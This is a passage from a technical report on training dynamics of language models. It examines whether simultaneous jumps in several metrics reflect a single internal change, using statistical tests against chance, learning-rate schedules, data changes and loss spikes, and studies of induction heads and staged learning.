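Researchers can allow for chance by making their choices before they see the data, and then running the same analysis on simulated series that have no common event. The test could work as follows:

1. Use pilot runs to choose the metrics, the rule for onsets, the smallest jump that counts and the tolerance for a coincidence. Write these choices down before training the main runs.
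2. Date each metric separately in the main runs. Record metrics without a large enough jump as having no onset.
3. Count the coinciding pairs. If the claim is about a few named metrics, measure only the gaps between those.
4. Generate many sets of simulated series with independent onsets, and analyze them with the same code at the same checkpoints.
5. If b of m simulated sets have at least as many coincidences as the real run, report a p-value of (b + 1)/(m + 1).

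*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a practical way to do the first two steps with less storage. Its authors fixed a rule for selecting checkpoints before they trained their confirmatory runs. They scanned each run every 100 steps, keeping only a few measurements and a short digital fingerprint of the network's state. Then they retrained the same runs from their seeds, saved full copies only at the selected steps, and used the fingerprints to check that the states matched. For test accuracy, they recorded the first time it reached 0.95, because some runs fell below this level again much later.

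The simulated series should resemble the real metrics, except that no common event makes them jump together. They need similar smooth learning curves, noise and dependence between neighbouring checkpoints, which researchers can estimate from parts of training without jumps. They also need realistic onset times. Researchers could, for example, draw these from the learning times of many tokens or unrelated metrics in the same run, so that the simulation includes the usual clustering of onsets early in training.

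The choice of simulated onset times can decide whether a count of coincidences looks like evidence of a connection. Suppose 34 of 190 pairs coincide in a run with nine intervals. If the simulated onsets are evenly spread in log time, about 21 pairs should coincide by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 34 looks like strong evidence. If half of the onsets normally fall in one early interval, about 53 pairs should coincide by chance, so 34 is fewer than expected.

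Researchers can use the same simulations to check whether the test would detect a real joint jump. They can insert a jump of known size at the same step in several series and count how often the test finds it, much as Rodionov did with artificial climate shifts. Without this check, a negative result might only mean that the metrics were too noisy or the checkpoints too far apart.

Models tend to learn a given token at a similar point in every run, so ten seeds that show the same coincidence are not ten independent tests, and multiplying their p-values would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Testing new metrics for the same proposed change, chosen before anyone has looked at their timing, would provide more independent evidence than adding seeds.

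## Schedules, data and step size as shared causes

Simultaneous jumps that are too regular to be chance may still come from changes to the training setup rather than to the network's structure. Engineers change the learning rate, the data and sometimes the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) during a run, and any of these changes can affect many metrics from the same step onwards.

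### Effective time

The number of steps is a poor measure of progress when the steps vary in size. Effective time, written s(t), is another measure of how far training has got by step t. One choice is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far. For plain gradient descent with very small steps, the weights w change at the rate

dw/dt = −η(t) × ∇L(w),

where η is the learning rate and L the loss. Since s grows at the rate η(t), dividing both sides by η(t) gives dw/ds = −∇L(w), and the learning rate disappears. The schedule then determines how fast the weights travel along their path, but not where the path leads.

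If metric i has the value gᵢ(s(t)), its slope is

dmᵢ/dt = gᵢ′(s) × s′(t).

The first factor differs between metrics, but the second, s′(t), is the same for all of them, so a change in s′(t) multiplies every slope by the same number.

Suppose the learning rate triples at step 10,000. Effective time s, measured in thousands of steps at the original rate, then advances three times as fast. Let an accuracy follow 1 − e^(−s/20) and a loss follow 2 + 2e^(−s/40), both smooth curves that level off.

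| Step | Effective time | Accuracy | Change | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6 | 0.26 | | 3.72 | |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.33 | +0.07 | 3.64 | −0.08 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.39 | +0.06 | 3.56 | −0.08 |
| 12,000 | 16 | 0.55 | +0.16 | 3.34 | −0.22 |
| 14,000 | 22 | 0.67 | +0.12 | 3.15 | −0.19 |

The break rule from the BERT study puts both onsets at step 10,000, although training only sped up there.

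Plotting one metric against the other removes the effect of speed, because s′(t) cancels from the ratio of their slopes. In this example,

accuracy = 1 − ((loss − 2)/2)²,

which is a smooth parabola with no bend at step 10,000. If a plot of this kind does have a kink at a suspected transition, a change of speed cannot be the whole explanation. A smooth plot tells us less, since two metrics that both follow one internal change would also produce it. A third metric, unrelated to the proposed mechanism, can help here. A change of speed should multiply its slope by the same factor.

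A higher learning rate can also bring separate onsets closer together. Raising the rate doesn't make a metric on a flat plateau jump right away, because the metric's slope is zero, but it reduces the number of steps until the metric takes off. Suppose two metrics take off at effective times 40 and 70, which at the original rate are steps 40,000 and 70,000. If the rate is tripled from step 10,000, they take off at steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the gap between them shrinks from 30,000 steps to 10,000.

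### Warm-up and decay

Training usually begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the warm-up typically takes 1–5% of the steps in pretraining and 3–10% in fine-tuning. After the warm-up, the rate may fall slowly along a cosine curve, or stay constant and then fall quickly over the last 10–20% of the run.

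In a linear warm-up that reaches a learning rate of η after W steps, the effective time at step t is the sum of the learning rates so far, ηt²/(2W). Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples effective time. On a logarithmic step axis, a metric that depends only on effective time changes twice as steeply as it would at a constant rate. Onsets also move closer together, so one at three times the effective time of another comes at only 1.7 times the step number. Researchers often double the step number between early checkpoints, so both onsets can easily fall between the same two checkpoints.

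Decay is harder to describe with effective time, because the learning rate also controls how much the weights jitter. Consider a single direction in which the loss has curvature h and the gradient contains independent noise ε with standard deviation σ. A step moves the distance x from the minimum to

(1 − ηh)x − ηε.

After many steps, the variance of x settles at about ησ²/(2h), and these fluctuations add about ησ²/4 to the average loss. If the learning rate η falls to a tenth of its value, this extra loss eventually falls to a tenth as well, in every noisy direction. If the learning rate affected only effective time, lowering it would only slow each metric down. A loss that starts to fall faster during learning-rate decay may therefore reflect smaller fluctuations in the weights, with no change in the network's mechanisms.

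### Three changes at one boundary

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented an unusually clear case in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models. The team trained the largest, with 375 billion weights, in two phases of 210,000 and 240,000 steps. At the boundary it made three changes:

- It changed the data mix, raising the share of web text and replacing some source code with worked reasoning about code.
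- It discarded the optimizer's state. The optimizer, AdamW, scales each weight's steps using running averages of the gradient and its square, and these had to start again from nothing.
- It dropped the learning rate to a ten-thousandth of its peak and raised it back to the same peak over 1,000 steps.

The training loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. It had fallen to 1.01 by step 50,000 of the second phase and averaged 0.98 over the final 1,000 steps. The K2 Team warns that the losses in the two phases are not directly comparable because the data differ.

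The learning rate averaged only about 5% of its peak over the first 100 steps, so together they amounted to roughly five steps at the full rate. The weights had probably moved very little, and most of the rise in training loss probably came from text that was harder to predict. If so, other metrics calculated on the current training batches could also jump while the network stayed almost the same, but metrics on a fixed set of test texts would not.

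The optimizer reset probably disturbed training only briefly. With the team's settings, the two running averages mainly reflect the last 10 and 20 steps, so they would have recovered within about 100 steps. The learning rate took ten times as long to recover. These are estimates from the published settings, because all three changes happened at once. To separate their effects, researchers would have to start several branches from the same checkpoint and make one change in each.

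Even more changed at the next boundary. The K2 Team averaged the weights of the last four checkpoints, raised the context length from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, changed the data again and restarted the learning-rate schedule. It also changed how it ran the benchmarks, so it cautions against reading the gaps in the benchmark curves at this point as performance gains. A new test procedure can make a whole set of scores jump even if the weights stay the same.

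### Data mix and data order

A change of data can also alter what the network learns, and then keeping the test texts fixed does not prevent simultaneous jumps. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced a set of language models and retrained some of them with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training. This reduced gender bias on a benchmark chosen to measure it. If several measures of bias began to move when the pronouns changed, the new data would be the obvious explanation. The measures might reflect a real change in the network, but they would have moved together because of when the researchers changed the data.

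A change in learning rate alters how fast the weights move along their path, but a change in data can send them in a new direction. The slopes of different metrics can then change by different factors, so the test of plotting one metric against another may show a kink even when only the data have changed.

Some data boundaries are less visible, such as the start of a second pass through the training text. Biderman and colleagues also trained each Pythia size on a version of the text without near-duplicates. This version has 207 billion tokens and the run uses 300 billion, so a second pass begins at about step 98,700. They found no evidence that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. Researchers can look up such boundaries and compare the checkpoints on either side.

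As in the induction head study, agreement between models of different sizes doesn't rule out these causes if the models share a training recipe. All the original Pythia sizes, for example, were trained on the same text in the same order. The K2 Team trained four models, with 3.7 to 36 billion weights, on the same collection of text. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly overlapped. Two of the models were trained on the batches in a different order from the other two, so the overlap doesn't depend on one particular order. However, all four shared the data mix and the number of steps, and the team had scaled the models' settings together. A bend at the same point in all four curves could come from this shared recipe.

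### Spikes and restarts

Unstable training can also produce a loss spike, a sharp, temporary rise in the training loss. A spike can disturb many metrics that depend on the same weights. The K2 Team counted 83 spikes in the first phase of its largest model's final training history. Half of them lasted four steps or fewer, so a saved checkpoint would rarely fall inside one. Some spikes were much larger. In one, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the loss passed through the same steps without a spike.

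The schedule also seems to affect when spikes happen. In the one K2 model whose learning rate followed a cosine decay, 91% of spikes began in the first 40% of the run, compared with between 43% and 67% in the runs that stayed at the peak rate. The K2 Team suggests that spikes continued in those runs because of the long stretch at the peak rate.

Restarts can have more lasting effects if they change the optimizer or the arithmetic precision. Chen and colleagues compared their BERT models at 300,000 steps partly because longer runs often needed restarts or changes of precision, which would "force artificial phase transitions late in training".

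A smooth training loss doesn't rule out a disturbance of this sort. In the K2 model with 3.7 billion weights, scores fell at the same checkpoint by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and about 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but the loss showed no spike. By the next checkpoint tested, both scores were higher than before the fall. The K2 Team does not identify a cause. A brief change in how the model formatted its answers could have lowered both scores, but so could a problem inside the network. A lasting reorganization is an unlikely explanation because the scores recovered so quickly.

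### A warm-up that brings two transitions together

Few studies vary the schedule and measure what happens to the gap between transitions. Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026), in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, did this with a masked diffusion language model, which writes by filling in hidden tokens over many steps. They trained a model with 170 million weights on web text and tested it on short gaps, such as a hidden word between "the" and "of". They used three probes:

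- The support probe tests whether the model prefers words that occur in the gap in other texts, such as "end", over equally common words that do not.
- The top-word probe tests whether, among the words that do occur there, the model gives the highest score to the most common one.
- The ranking probe takes pairs of these words and tests whether the model prefers the more common one.

They dated each transition by the first checkpoint at which the score had made 90% of its largest gain, which falls near the end of the change rather than at its onset. In the main runs, the support transition came first in all three seeds. They then repeated the experiment with one seed and a 384-step warm-up.

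The table gives the dates in millions of training tokens. The last column is a prediction based on effective time. Each step used 409,600 tokens, so the warm-up lasted about 157 million tokens. If the warm-up was linear and the learning rate was constant in the main runs, the warm-up provided only half as much effective time as the same number of tokens at the full learning rate, and should have delayed every transition by about 79 million tokens.

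| Probe | Main schedule, mean of three seeds | With warm-up, one seed | Predicted with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 116.3 | 186.8 | 195 |
| Top word | 234.3 | 191.7 | 313 |
| Ranking | 247.4 | 255.6 | 326 |

The gap between the first two transitions shrank from 118 million tokens (288 steps) to about 5 million (12 steps). Anyone who saw only the run with the warm-up could easily have mistaken the two transitions for one event. The ranking transition still came clearly later. Müller and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap depends on the schedule but that the order does not reverse.

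The prediction is close for the support probe but far off for the other two, so a single clock doesn't explain the whole result. The dating rule may account for part of the mismatch, because it measures each score against its own peak within the first 354 million tokens. A model slowed by a warm-up may reach a lower peak in that period, and so pass 90% of it sooner. When the group trained one of the main runs for longer, the top-word score did not peak until 452 million tokens. A fixed threshold, such as an accuracy of 0.45, would avoid this problem.

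The new gap is also uncertain because it comes from one seed. Under the main schedule, the timing of the top-word transition had a standard deviation of 22 million tokens across seeds, more than four times the gap. Another seed with the same warm-up might have shown two separate transitions. The support transition was delayed by 70 million tokens, much more than its variation of about 6 million between seeds, so the schedule very probably caused that delay.

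### Early jumps in Pythia

Two recent studies report sudden changes very early in the training of Pythia models. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked token vectors through the layers of Pythia-1.4B at 19 checkpoints. For each document and layer, they calculated how far the document's average vector was from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document, and in how many directions its vectors varied. Plotting these two numbers against each other at every layer gives each document a path through a two-dimensional space.

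They tracked two metrics of this movement. The first is the share of points from the deeper half of the network that lie in the region where trained models usually end up. The second is an inertia coefficient, α, from the equation

next movement = α × (last movement) + (a push that depends on the current position) + noise.

If α is zero, the movement at one layer does not carry over to the next. α was about 0.29 across 156 untrained networks and about zero across eight trained models. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of points in the region jumped from almost none to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512, while α dropped to near zero. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition.

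*The Ignition Index* measures how abruptly probe accuracy changes from layer to layer. In Pythia-410M, this metric averaged 39.6 before step 256 and 66.0 after it. The paper suggests that the increase may reflect early learning about word pairs or token positions.

Pythia's schedule makes both results hard to interpret. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) describes every model size as training for 143,000 steps, with a warm-up followed by cosine decay. A warm-up usually takes 1–5% of the run, which here would be 1,430 to 7,150 steps. Step 512 is 0.36% of the way through, so both changes came during the warm-up unless it was about a third as long as the usual minimum.

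If the warm-up was linear and still under way, the learning rate doubled between steps 256 and 512, and these 256 steps contained three times as much effective time as all the earlier steps combined. Two changes that would look separate at a constant learning rate could easily both fall in this interval. The same is true of any other doubling of the step count during the warm-up, so this explains why early changes cluster, but not why they clustered at this point. The model was also trained on more than 500 million tokens between the two steps, and no public checkpoint exists from that interval.

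The two metrics that Song and colleagues used, α and the share of points inside a region, also overlap. The researchers could reproduce the drop in α by assigning one value to points inside the region and another to points outside, then weighting these values by the share of points in each group. Once the share has jumped, the drop in α adds little evidence. The metrics are not identical, because before training many points already lay in the region while α still had the value typical of an untrained network. The share can also jump after gradual movement if many points cross the region's boundary together. A third metric, which measures whether nearby paths through the layers converge, turned positive without a jump, but estimating it required combining several checkpoints, which could have hidden a jump.

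*The Ignition Index* reports no significant change point for Pythia-1.4B and attributes the extreme values at steps 256 to 1,000 to problems with curve fitting.

The change found by Song and colleagues could still be real. The eight trained models came from four institutions with different data and training recipes, yet all of them ended up in the same region, which Pythia's warm-up can't explain. The warm-up may explain only why the change was so fast and why the two metrics changed together.

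Researchers could test this by retraining the model with a linear warm-up twice as long as the original. If the jump depends on effective time, it should move later by a factor of √2, to between steps 362 and 724. If it depends on the learning rate reaching a certain level, it should move to between steps 512 and 1,024. If it depends only on how much text the model has been trained on, it should stay where it was. The experiment would need only about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the original run, and researchers could save checkpoints often enough to see whether the two metrics change together.

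### Plotting against distance instead of steps

Chen and colleagues considered whether a change in step size could have produced the two onsets in BERT. The learning-rate schedule is not an obvious cause, because the warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the first onset, and the rate then fell steadily. But step size also depends on the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, so steps can become larger even while the learning rate falls.

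They therefore replotted the loss and both syntax scores against three other measures of progress:

- the overall size of the weights (their Euclidean norm)
- the distance of the weights from their starting values
- the length of the path the weights had travelled, found by adding up the distances between saved checkpoints

The changes remained abrupt on all three scales. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the whole network moved faster for a while, because that would have spread the changes out on a distance scale.

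The path length is approximate because it is measured in straight lines between checkpoints. In a random walk, the straight-line distance across k steps is about √k step lengths, so with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the measured length would be about 3% of the true length. Real training is less random, but the measured length still depends on checkpoint spacing. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints less often later in training, which makes the measured path shorter for the same number of steps. This compresses that part of the plot and can make a rise look steeper. The other two measures do not have this problem.

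All three measures also combine every weight in the network. Suppose 1% of the weights begin to move three times as far per interval and the rest move as before. The squared distance covered in an interval grows by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, so the distance grows by only 4%. If a few attention heads began to change faster, the horizontal axis would hardly be affected, but the plot could still show an abrupt change.

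The control can also make a real reorganization look gradual. If one mechanism replaces another over 1,000 steps while the weights move ten times as fast as usual, the change takes up as much of the distance axis as 10,000 ordinary steps. In BERT, the size of the weights began to grow faster at the second onset. This could be a cause of the jump in grammar scores, or one internal change could have produced both, and a plot against distance can't show which.

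Replotting also cannot detect a change of data, since new data can redirect the weights without moving them faster. Chen and colleagues' experiments on syntactic attention are stronger evidence against an outside cause. When they encouraged or discouraged it, the onsets moved or disappeared, although the learning-rate schedule stayed the same.

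## Small models in which the mechanism is known

Researchers can intervene more precisely on small models trained on artificial tasks than on BERT, because they know which computation solves the task and can measure or replace each part of it. This lets them check whether a joint jump corresponds to one change inside the network. Several of these studies also kept the learning rate and the kind of data constant throughout training, so the outside causes described in the last section cannot explain their jumps.

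### One drop in loss from three subcircuits

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The model had to give that image's label. The labels were random in every input, so the model could not memorize them and had to look up the answer in the input.

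Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while because the model was choosing between the two labels in its context. Then the loss fell abruptly to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. Induction strength, an internal metric defined as the attention a head gives to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one, jumped in the same period.

To find out what had changed, the group replaced part of the computation with a perfect version from the start of training and let the network learn the rest, a method they call clamping. For these tests they kept only the strongest second-layer head.

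| Clamped part | Still to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

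Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop. The first layer attends to the previous token and passes it on, the induction head matches the last image to an earlier one, and the same head copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

A toy model shows why parts that learn smoothly on their own can produce a jump together. The group's version has three lists of numbers whose products must match a target. With one number in each list and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

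da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

Each of the numbers a, b and c hardly changes while the other two are small. The table shows when the product abc reaches each of three levels if the numbers still to be learned start at 0.01 and the others are already 1.

| Numbers to be learned | Product reaches 0.1 | Reaches 0.5 | Reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Two | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Three | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

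The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about two units of time in every row. Only the wait before it differs, and in the last row the wait is so long that the rise looks almost vertical on a plot of the whole run. The three numbers also jump during the rise, so someone tracking them separately would see three internal metrics and the loss change at once. Each number grows faster because the other two have grown, and no further event causes the changes.

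Copying is learned smoothly when the rest of the circuit is clamped during training, but metrics from ordinary checkpoints can't reveal this. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from normal training, gave each one a perfect match operation and measured the loss, which should isolate the copying subcircuit. The loss still showed a jump, because the unfinished parts of the circuit had delayed the learning of copying during normal training.

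The group also found that adding character classes to the data delayed the drop by slowing the matching subcircuit, but did not slow copying. Adding labels slowed copying but did not slow matching. Two unrelated difficulties could thus delay the same joint jump. Since each subcircuit's progress depends on the other's, their metrics would probably shift together in both cases and pass the timing test for a single event, even though the subcircuits are separate.

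Clamping the first layer makes the remaining task slightly easier, because it separates two signals that the real network has to store in the same activations. An easier task should produce a less pronounced plateau, but there was still a plateau when the network had to learn matching and copying together.

The full network also had many spare heads. Removing any second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others together could replace it. Experiments that remove one head at a time can therefore miss heads that contribute to a jump.

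### Three jumps in accuracy, three circuits

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem that the model cannot solve by copying. The model gets four items with their labels and then a new item to label. Each of three hidden tasks assigns labels to the 64 item classes differently, so the model must work out from the examples which task applies. The main model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier.

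Accuracy rose in three jumps separated by plateaus. The group tracked three attention metrics in each layer: how much the new item attends to itself, how much it attends to the labels, and how much each label attends to its own item. The table lists the pattern that dominated each layer.

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | New item to itself | New item to itself |
| About 75% | New item to labels | New item to itself |
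| 100% | Labels to their items | New item to labels |

At first the model ignores the examples and relies on what it has memorized about the new item, which leaves one candidate label per task. It then uses the labels in the examples but not the items, and finally it uses the item-label pairs. Each jump marks a reorganization because the mechanism that produces the outputs changes.

The first two metrics partly measure the same thing, because a head that gives less attention to the new item itself must give more to the examples. The third is measured at other positions. The group set the phase boundaries from accuracy alone, placing one wherever accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps, and compared the attention curves with these boundaries on a plot.

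A calculation links the second circuit to accuracy more firmly than the timing does. Take two tasks with no item–label pairs in common, K classes, K labels and no repeated items. The new item then has two candidate labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the examples, it can't be the answer, and the model can choose the other with certainty. The probability of this is 4/(K − 1), so the circuit should reach an accuracy of

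½ + 2/(K − 1).

This gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. When the group trained models that could form only this circuit, the models' accuracy closely matched these values.

The formula also explains why a circuit can form without a visible jump in accuracy. With 128 classes, the second circuit would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points over guessing between two labels. In the main experiment with three tasks, models with 128 or 256 classes went straight from the first plateau to the third. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the second phase can't be seen in accuracy when there are many classes.

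Accuracy also rose smoothly with two heads per layer. One head settled into the first circuit and the other developed the third. Around step 30,000, the second head's attention metrics showed a pattern like the middle circuit, but the accuracy curve showed no corresponding change. In a model with several heads, one head can reorganize without interrupting the outputs, so a smooth accuracy curve is weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same.

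### Attention that improves before the loss falls

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that the internal change began well before the behavioural one. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. The first output copies the first input, so the sequence 3, 5, 16 should produce 3, 8, 4. Their model used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally makes attention weights positive and sum to one.

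The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. On the plateau, the model already got the first output right, but it tended to repeat one token for the rest. Gopalani and Hu followed three other metrics:

- Repetition is the share of outputs that equal the next output. It climbed to about 0.8 within 50 steps and later fell.
- Representation similarity is the average cosine between the network's internal vectors at different output positions. It reached about 0.95, which means that the vectors were almost parallel, and later fell too.
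- Attention progress is the share of attention on the inputs that each output needs. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8.

Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but attention progress rose clearly and the other two metrics were already falling. Someone who waited for all four metrics to jump at once would have dated the change too late or missed it.

The repetition and similarity metrics overlap heavily. The final layer first rescales each vector to a standard size, so vectors that point in exactly the same direction produce the same output. Strong repetition therefore almost follows from near-parallel vectors. The two metrics can still differ, as they did on another task where correct outputs never repeat a token immediately. There, the model rarely output the same token twice in a row, but similarity still reached 0.8.

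Interventions show that attention was the bottleneck. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by ten from the start, similarity peaked at about 0.6 and the model learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. Starting with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained model removed the plateau almost entirely, but starting with a fully trained MLP layer did not.

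The main internal change in the experiment is thus the slow growth of the correct attention pattern, which has an abrupt effect on the loss. This is close to growth in this report's sense because the pattern strengthens steadily, although the outputs switch from repeating a token to computing sums. Gopalani and Hu found similar results with softmax attention and larger models. They also found near-parallel vectors very early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, although the public checkpoints give less precise timing.

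### Stages in the shape of the loss

The studies described above chose metrics to suit a known mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues instead used one general metric to divide training into stages, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour. Their main example was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights.

The metric is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, then apart from a logarithmic factor,

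V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. For two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume a hundred times smaller. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is ½ and the volume shrinks only tenfold. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A low value therefore means that many changes to the weights do little harm, and one can read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

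The researchers estimated λ at a checkpoint by moving the weights at random, with a pull back to their starting values, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. The estimates were stable anyway, and Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining why is an open problem.

They then smoothed the curve of λ estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the step count was close to zero, so each stage is a period when λ rises or falls between two brief plateaus.

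| Steps | Changes in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions come to follow the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900–6,500 | The model learns common longer sequences and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | None found |

Some changes happened close to a boundary. The match with token-pair frequencies was best at around step 900, and removing the model's information about position did not affect its loss until about then. However, the induction circuit started forming before a boundary and finished after it, so a boundary in λ does not necessarily separate one mechanism from the next.

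The group also found five stages in a small linear regression transformer, similar to the models whose trajectory PCA appeared earlier. In the first stage it learned to predict zero regardless of the examples, and in the second it learned to use them. In the third and fourth, it became worse at handling unusually large inputs while λ fell and many weights in its final normalization layer shrank to zero. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth.

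### Whether one metric's boundaries make agreement easy

If stages cover the whole run, every change falls within one of them, so assigning a change to a stage means little. A match with a stage boundary is more informative, but it can also happen by chance, especially when there are several boundaries. Suppose a metric's onset is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000, and counts as a match if it lies within a factor of 1.2 of one of the four boundaries. The chance of a match is then about 22%, so a researcher who tries ten unrelated metrics should expect about two matches.

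Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them. They report the stages where they found nothing, which suggests that their search was not flexible enough to find a change for every stage. They don't report how often metrics changed far from any boundary, which readers would need to know to judge the matches.

The boundaries depend on choices that the group lists: checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance for a slope near zero. Once these are fixed, a program can place the boundaries without further judgment. The first four language-model stages appeared in all five seeds, though the last stage split into further stages in three of them. But in the regression model, the group could detect only one of the four boundaries from the curvature of the loss. Anyone who had started from curvature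 would have divided the run differently and perhaps found other metrics that matched that division.

The stages are therefore useful for deciding which parts of training to examine. The evidence that an induction circuit formed is the attention scores and the improvement in in-context learning, and this evidence would be just as convincing without the stage boundaries.

### A second look at the same language model

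*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) studied the same model with a metric called susceptibility. Small random shifts to the weights of one attention head can raise the average loss, and they can raise the loss on a particular token by more than the average. Susceptibility measures how strongly these two effects go together. It is negative if shifts that raise the average loss also tend to raise the loss on that token by even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities.

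For tokens that complete a repeated pair, these numbers began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and started rising rapidly sometime before step 10,000. An earlier measure of how strongly the induction heads read from the previous-token heads followed a similar course, rising gradually from about step 2,000 and more steeply from about step 8,500. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores changed mostly after step 8,500.

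Two of these metrics first move clearly at about step 2,000, and the other two do so more than 6,000 steps later. The sharpest bends in all four may still be fairly close together. Because the metrics describe one circuit, the early movement probably reflects the same development as the later movement, before it had much effect on attention or predictions.

The study also found, unexpectedly, that the susceptibilities of spaces and line breaks began to change from about step 1,000. By step 9,000, some of these tokens formed a separate cluster on a two-dimensional map of the data. By the end of training, a token's place in the cluster depended on how many spaces came before it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to count spaces, although they have not worked out how. The overall pattern was similar in all four seeds they examined.

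This development overlapped with the stages in which the induction circuit formed, so the changes in λ during those stages may not be due to that circuit alone. The maps don't show exactly when the development occurred, because they cover only four checkpoints, which the group chose to match the ends of existing stages. The susceptibility curves are better evidence of its timing because they cover the whole run.

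### A joint jump derived from theory

All these experiments measured whether attention and loss changed together. Lavie and colleagues instead derived the answer for a single-layer attention model that learns to output the previous token at every position, as the first half of an induction circuit does. They used Bayesian statistics to calculate the most probable attention pattern after training on P sequences.

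For softmax attention, a single number describes the pattern. If m is this number and a sequence has L tokens, the attention pattern is

(1 − m) × (equal attention to all L tokens) + m × (attention to the previous token only).

With 25 tokens and m = 0.5, the previous token gets a weight of 0.52 and each of the others 0.02. A quantity like m that summarizes the state of a whole system is called an order parameter. In this theory, m also determines the loss.

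Many more settings of the weights produce nearly equal attention than produce a strong preference for one token, which makes a small m more probable. The training data make a large m more probable, and their effect grows with P. The balance resembles a landscape with two valleys, in which the deepest point marks the most probable pattern. With little data, the valley near equal attention is deeper. At about 300 sequences in the group's main example, the two are equally deep. With more data the copying valley is deeper, so the most probable m jumps there without passing through the values in between. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

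Attention and loss must jump at the same amount of data because m determines both. If J is a joint jump as the amount of data increases, then P(J | S) = 1 follows from the derivation. The agreement between the two metrics adds no information beyond m.

Linear attention behaves differently because its weights don't have to sum to one. Attention and loss still change together, but without a jump. The theory uses two order parameters, one for equal attention and one for copying. The first grows continuously from zero once P passes a threshold, which the theory puts at about 23 sequences in the same example. The loss falls quickly and then levels off. At several hundred sequences, equal attention gradually gives way to copying and the loss declines slowly.

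Lavie and colleagues checked these predictions by training a separate set of networks for each amount of data, and the results agreed closely with the theory for both kinds of attention. They also correctly predicted how the thresholds move with sequence length and vocabulary size. For linear attention, some training runs got stuck in a worse solution, and they reported only the runs that reached the best solution. The derivation also assumes random tokens, very wide networks and a model that gets the correct previous token as its training target, so it may not carry over to language models.

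As in the BERT experiment with datasets of different sizes, the horizontal axis is the amount of data, not training time. The theory predicts that a network will end up copying if it is trained on slightly more than the critical number of sequences, but not if it is trained on slightly fewer. It does not predict that attention and loss jump at the same step within either run. Lavie and colleagues plotted some training paths for linear attention and noted that they don't follow the slope of the theoretical landscape, because training changes the attention pattern only indirectly, by adjusting the weights.

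The experiments of Gopalani and Hu show how different the effects of more data and more training can be. Their model used linear attention, for which the copying theory predicts a gentle change as the amount of data increases. During training, however, its loss fell abruptly, long after its attention pattern had begun to improve gradually. This does not contradict the theory, because the tasks differ. To connect the two results, researchers could train copying models with slightly more and slightly less data than the threshold, and record m and the loss at closely spaced checkpoints.
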